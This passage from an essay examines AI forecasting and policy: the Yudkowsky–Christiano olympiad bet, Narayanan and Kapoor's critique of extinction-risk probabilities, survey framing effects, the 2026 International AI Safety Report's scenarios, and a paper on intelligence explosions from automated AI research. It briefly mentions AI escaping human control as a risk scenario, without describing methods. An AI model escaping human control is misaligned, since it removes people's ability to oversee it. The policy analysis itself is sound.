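Forecasters can overestimate AI progress as well as underestimate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. But they expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of 2025, and it was 81%.

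In late 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combination of forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030, much closer to the team's view than to the panel's. Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, moved later between 2025 and 2026, but this could have happened even if its forecasters hadn't lost confidence. Someone who always gives an event a 25% chance of happening in the next twelve months will always have a median about 2.4 years away, so her date moves a year later with every year in which the event doesn't happen.

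The team's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its original model had, and the team says that changes to the model mattered more than new evidence. Three months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their median forecasts to dates more than a year sooner. A reader who deferred to the latest figure each time would have changed her plans twice within a year. Anyone who followed the reasoning could see that the first change corrected the team's account of how AI would speed up research, while the second was mostly a response to METR's new measurements.

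### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had long disagreed about how suddenly AI would transform the world, and in February 2022 they looked for an event to which they would assign different odds. They chose an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, though Yudkowsky had said the chance was higher. The prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* lists Christiano's final figure for gold as 8%. He gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025.

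OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that its AI had reached gold-medal standard, and Google reported the same result within days. Yudkowsky had won.

The stake was one bit of "epistemic credit". A bit is a factor of two, and Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted them equally on this kind of question should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one. A bet appeals to people who can't judge the arguments mainly because they can adjust their trust in this way without understanding either man's theory of AI.

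But neither man had thought gold likely. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50%. A commenter had suggested at the time that they look for something Yudkowsky considered much more likely than not and Christiano considered unlikely, which would have been more informative to listeners. Such an event is hard to find when two people expect similar things in the next few years and disagree mainly about what comes later.

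They also had to agree on what would count. Christiano's question was about an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky was willing to bet that the ability would exist by the end of 2025, perhaps shown on old problems that the AI had not seen in training. The result in July settled both versions but left open what a gold medal meant. A commenter on a separate wager, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, argued that proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities from winning an olympiad.

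Christiano dealt with this by writing down in advance how losing would change his views. He thought a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. In the institute's smaller project, neither group's median moved that far after eight weeks of argument.

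## Whether governments should act on probabilities that cannot be explained

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked only their credibility on the mathematics olympiad. A government that acts on a forecast of AI risk spends other people's money or stops them from doing something they want to do, and those people can reasonably ask why. A minister who restricts AI owes them an explanation whether the forecast is one scientist's 20% or a panel's median of 3%. A decision based on the median may be harder to explain, since a median isn't the conclusion of any one argument.

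### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that policymakers who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and that no published estimate of extinction risk from AI meets this standard. Policymakers can get the explanation only from the forecaster. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because people are free to ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would definitely burden some people and companies in order to reduce a speculative risk.

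They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. For AI, people have used the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but we can't use any of these to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. This works because asteroids are a purely physical system. The risk from AI depends on inventions and politics, for which nobody has a comparable theory.

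Finally, a forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a forecaster who is excellent at elections wouldn't convince anyone by announcing that aliens will land within a year. They also argue that you can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does too except that they never go below 1%. When the true probability *p* is below 1%, the second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by (1% − *p*)², which is at most 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead.

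Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both similarly, and their scores differ only on events with a true chance below 1%. The better forecaster would then have about a 95% chance of being ahead after 80,000 questions, or after 800 if all of them concerned such rare events. Even 800 questions is more than four times the number in the 2022 tournament, and skill at judging other rare events might not carry over to AI. But detecting exaggeration would take far fewer than a trillion questions.

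Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. They argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They don't discuss in any detail why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

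They do accept forecasts of AI's test results or economic effects, where people can build up a relevant record, and they praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that present only the combined numbers, a view that applies the justification norm to an aggregate. They largely kept to this position in 2025, when they argued for treating AI as a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread, and again favored building society's resilience over restricting AI's development.

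### Deciding without an estimate

A minister who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do. If halting AI development for a year would be worth its cost at any risk above 5%, a minister who rejects the halt as too expensive is treating the risk as below 5%, even if she never gives a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor make judgements of this kind themselves. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on the essay asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. They also recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Both questions are fair. If a government decides not to act, the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are also owed an explanation, because that decision relies on a controversial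 belief too.

Governments already use rough probabilities for events without close precedents. The Good Judgment Project made such forecasts for US intelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that measuring forecasters' skill has been invaluable in geopolitics. They also concede that no event has one correct reference class and that human extinction from AI differs from other events only in degree. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus defends probabilities as a complement to scenarios and other tools, partly because people can track who forecasts AI progress well. Being able to track forecasters' skill is a good reason to forecast AI progress, but nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction.

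Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that a government needs to know how much a policy would lower the risk, which can't be worked out from a single probability of doom. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it. There is no equivalent estimate for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product people will buy. Two forecasters could both say 5% even though one assumes strict regulation and the other assumes none.

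A minister could instead rely on arguments without numbers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety declared in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and gave no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but call it admirably blunt. The public can examine each step of an argument. But an argument that AI might escape human control doesn't show whether to spend a million dollars or a hundred billion on preventing it, so anyone setting a budget still needs some idea of the size of the risk.

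### How the question changes the answer

Even if a minister wants to use the probabilities, they depend heavily on whom she asks and how. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more, so estimates within the middle half of this one group differed by up to a factor of 48.

The format of the answer can matter far more than this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the answers about a millionfold, which would turn a risk of 5% into 1 in 20 million. A minister would treat a 5% risk as an emergency but could safely ignore one of 1 in 20 million. This result counts more against opinion polls than against expert panels.

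Officials also interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousandth of that. They complain that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and that policymakers then take only a vague fear from them.

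AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, has found a similar problem with dates. It asks some researchers when machines will outperform people at every task, which it calls high-level machine intelligence, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives median answers of 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. Both come from a 2023 survey, which was still the newest large survey of experts in early 2026.

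Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job. Yet the two medians are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this is because full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. But AI Impacts told respondents to both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. It seems more likely that "every task" and "every occupation" bring different things to mind, and that few people have checked that their dates are consistent.

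The medians are also unstable. In the survey a year earlier, they were 2060 and 2164, so one moved 13 years closer and the other 48. A minister planning pensions or retraining would need the reasoning behind these dates to choose between them, and the medians don't include it.

### A report that lists views without counting them

Governments can also ask experts to describe what they know and where they disagree, without combining their forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) does this, as part of a series that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. More than 30 people wrote it, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Outside specialists, senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts. The writers incorporated the comments they thought appropriate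 and had full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations.

Kapoor was one of the report's writers, and Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers. They may not agree with everything in it, since a disclaimer says that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government. The disclaimer lets people with very different opinions work on the same text, but readers can't tell which of them would reject a particular sentence.

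Where experts disagree, the writers usually give each side's view and cite sources, without saying how many people hold it. For example, some experts expect current training methods to stop producing gains, while others expect AI to speed up its own development. The writers also grade the evidence. They treat the harm from AI-generated fakes as well documented, and say that evidence about future abilities relies more on models, laboratory studies and theory. They take clear positions when they think the evidence allows it, such as that current systems could not yet escape human control permanently.

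This meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons better than a median does. But "some experts" could mean half the field or three people, so a minister can find support for almost any policy she already prefers.

The writers use four scenarios for progress up to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which advises governments on economic policy. They consider all four plausible and assign no probabilities to them.

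| Progress | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft, flat since about 1960 |
| Slows | A useful assistant | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Continues | Does many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips over five decades |
| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

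The last column illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reference classes. Each scenario has a precedent, and nobody knows which one AI will follow.

The range is so wide partly because small differences in annual growth compound. The writers estimate that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Over four years, that becomes a factor of 16 to about 1,300. They also give two figures for how much the computing power used to train the largest models could grow by 2030, 125-fold and about 3,000-fold. Both assume fivefold growth a year, but the first covers three years and the second about five.

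Investment might not keep up, because training the next models could cost $1 billion to $10 billion each, and they may not earn this back. Nobody knows whether AI's skill at mathematics and programming will carry over to other work. And if AI speeds up AI research, past growth rates may be a poor guide. In a small pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years' worth of progress would soon take only two, while superforecasters gave 8%.

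The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and part of the range already looks out of date. In May 2026, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours, which means that AI had roughly reached the level on software tasks that the slowest scenario describes for 2030.

### What 22 authors were willing to sign

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues tried to state what people with different views and interests could agree on in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that years of AI progress are compressed into months or less because AI systems have taken over the work of improving AI. The 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, who have warned about AI for years. They also include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, whose companies are trying to automate this research.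 According to the Greek news site InfoCom, Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity.

The authors don't give a probability of extinction, or even of an intelligence explosion. They say preliminary evidence suggests that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare. Much of their evidence can be checked. For example, they cite Anthropic's report that AI did 1% of the company's AI research with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Anthropic produced these figures itself, which is one reason the authors want governments to require standard reports and outside audits.

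The main calculation depends on a quantity called *r*, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software means more or better AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, because this gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and slows if *r* is below 1. An earlier study of three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

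Using the average of that study's results, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take:

**4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months**

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This formula has the same form as the one titotal criticised in the *AI 2027* model and would reach infinity in under 19 months. But Chan and colleagues derive the 76% from published estimates and acknowledge that physical limits would stop progress long before infinity.

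A sceptic can use a different value of *r*. If it were 0.8 and everything else stayed the same, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and nine of them would take more than six years. The uncertainty ranges for two of the three research areas include 0.8. The paper also describes the evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion as mixed. A minister could explain this calculation and its weaknesses to the public much more easily than she could explain a forecaster's bare estimate of 20%.

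The list of names may make the agreement look broader than it is, because people who disagreed could decline to sign. Yann LeCun, often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather of AI", took no part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes observers who see the current use of AI in research as mundane, like switching from paper to spreadsheets.

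People can agree that a danger deserves attention without agreeing on how likely it is or what to do about it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the researchers disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth.

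### A minister with estimates of 0.4% and 20%

Suppose one adviser tells a minister that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.4% and another says 20%. The minister doesn't need to decide who is right if a policy is worth its cost at both figures. The table uses invented costs and effects, and assumes that a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage.

| Policy | Share of the risk it removes | Cost | Benefit at 0.4% | Benefit at 20% |
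|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | 1% | $1 billion | $4 billion | $200 billion |
| Better medical and cyber defences | 5% | $10 billion | $20 billion | $1 trillion |
| A one-year halt to AI development | 10% | $500 billion | $40 billion | $2 trillion |

The first two policies are worthwhile at either estimate, so she can explain them without defending a number. Both would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's survival, since better medical defences also help against natural epidemics. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies of this kind. Chan and colleagues also ask for medical countermeasures, emergency plans and independent measurement of AI progress.

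But the result depends on how much of the risk each policy removes, which may be as hard to estimate as the risk itself. If audits removed only 0.1% of the risk, they would not be worth $1 billion at the lower estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions partly because they believe a halt would make extinction more likely. If they are right, a higher estimate of the risk makes a halt look worse. Advisers who disagree about a halt may therefore need to discuss its effects more than their probabilities.

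If the minister accepts the table's figures, the halt does require her to choose between the advisers. She can't avoid that choice by averaging their estimates. The mean is 10.2%, which makes the halt worth about $1 trillion, twice its cost. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 3.1%, which makes it worth $310 billion, well below its cost. Whether an industry shuts down for a year would then depend on an averaging method that few voters have heard of.

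Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. This could well be true, but an insurer has to charge for the average loss even though most houses never burn down. If the minister must act before learning which adviser is right, and thinks they are equally likely to be right, the ordinary mean is the right figure for expected damage. If she can wait, learning more may help her far more than a better way of averaging.

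She can also prepare for strong measures without using them yet. Chan and colleagues suggest developing ways to pause particular research at data centres and to verify international agreements, then activating them as evidence emerges. GovAI's summary of the paper also mentions a limit on how fast AI's abilities grow. Two advisers whose estimates are 0.4% and 20% might both accept a burdensome rule that takes effect only after a specified warning sign, the first because he doesn't expect to see the sign and the second because she does.

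Such a rule has to take effect even if the advisers still disagree when the sign appears. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, one of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. An intelligence explosion might also leave little time to respond, so a government that waited for everyone to agree could act too late. Chan and colleagues warn, however, that a government could abuse a badly designed rule to slow down every company except one it favours.

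The wording of the warning sign matters as much as the wording of a survey. Suppose the law required a pause once AI did half of a company's AI research. Anthropic's figure for work that AI leads under high-level supervision was 26% in August 2026, which would not trigger the pause. But according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic also estimates that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, which would trigger it.
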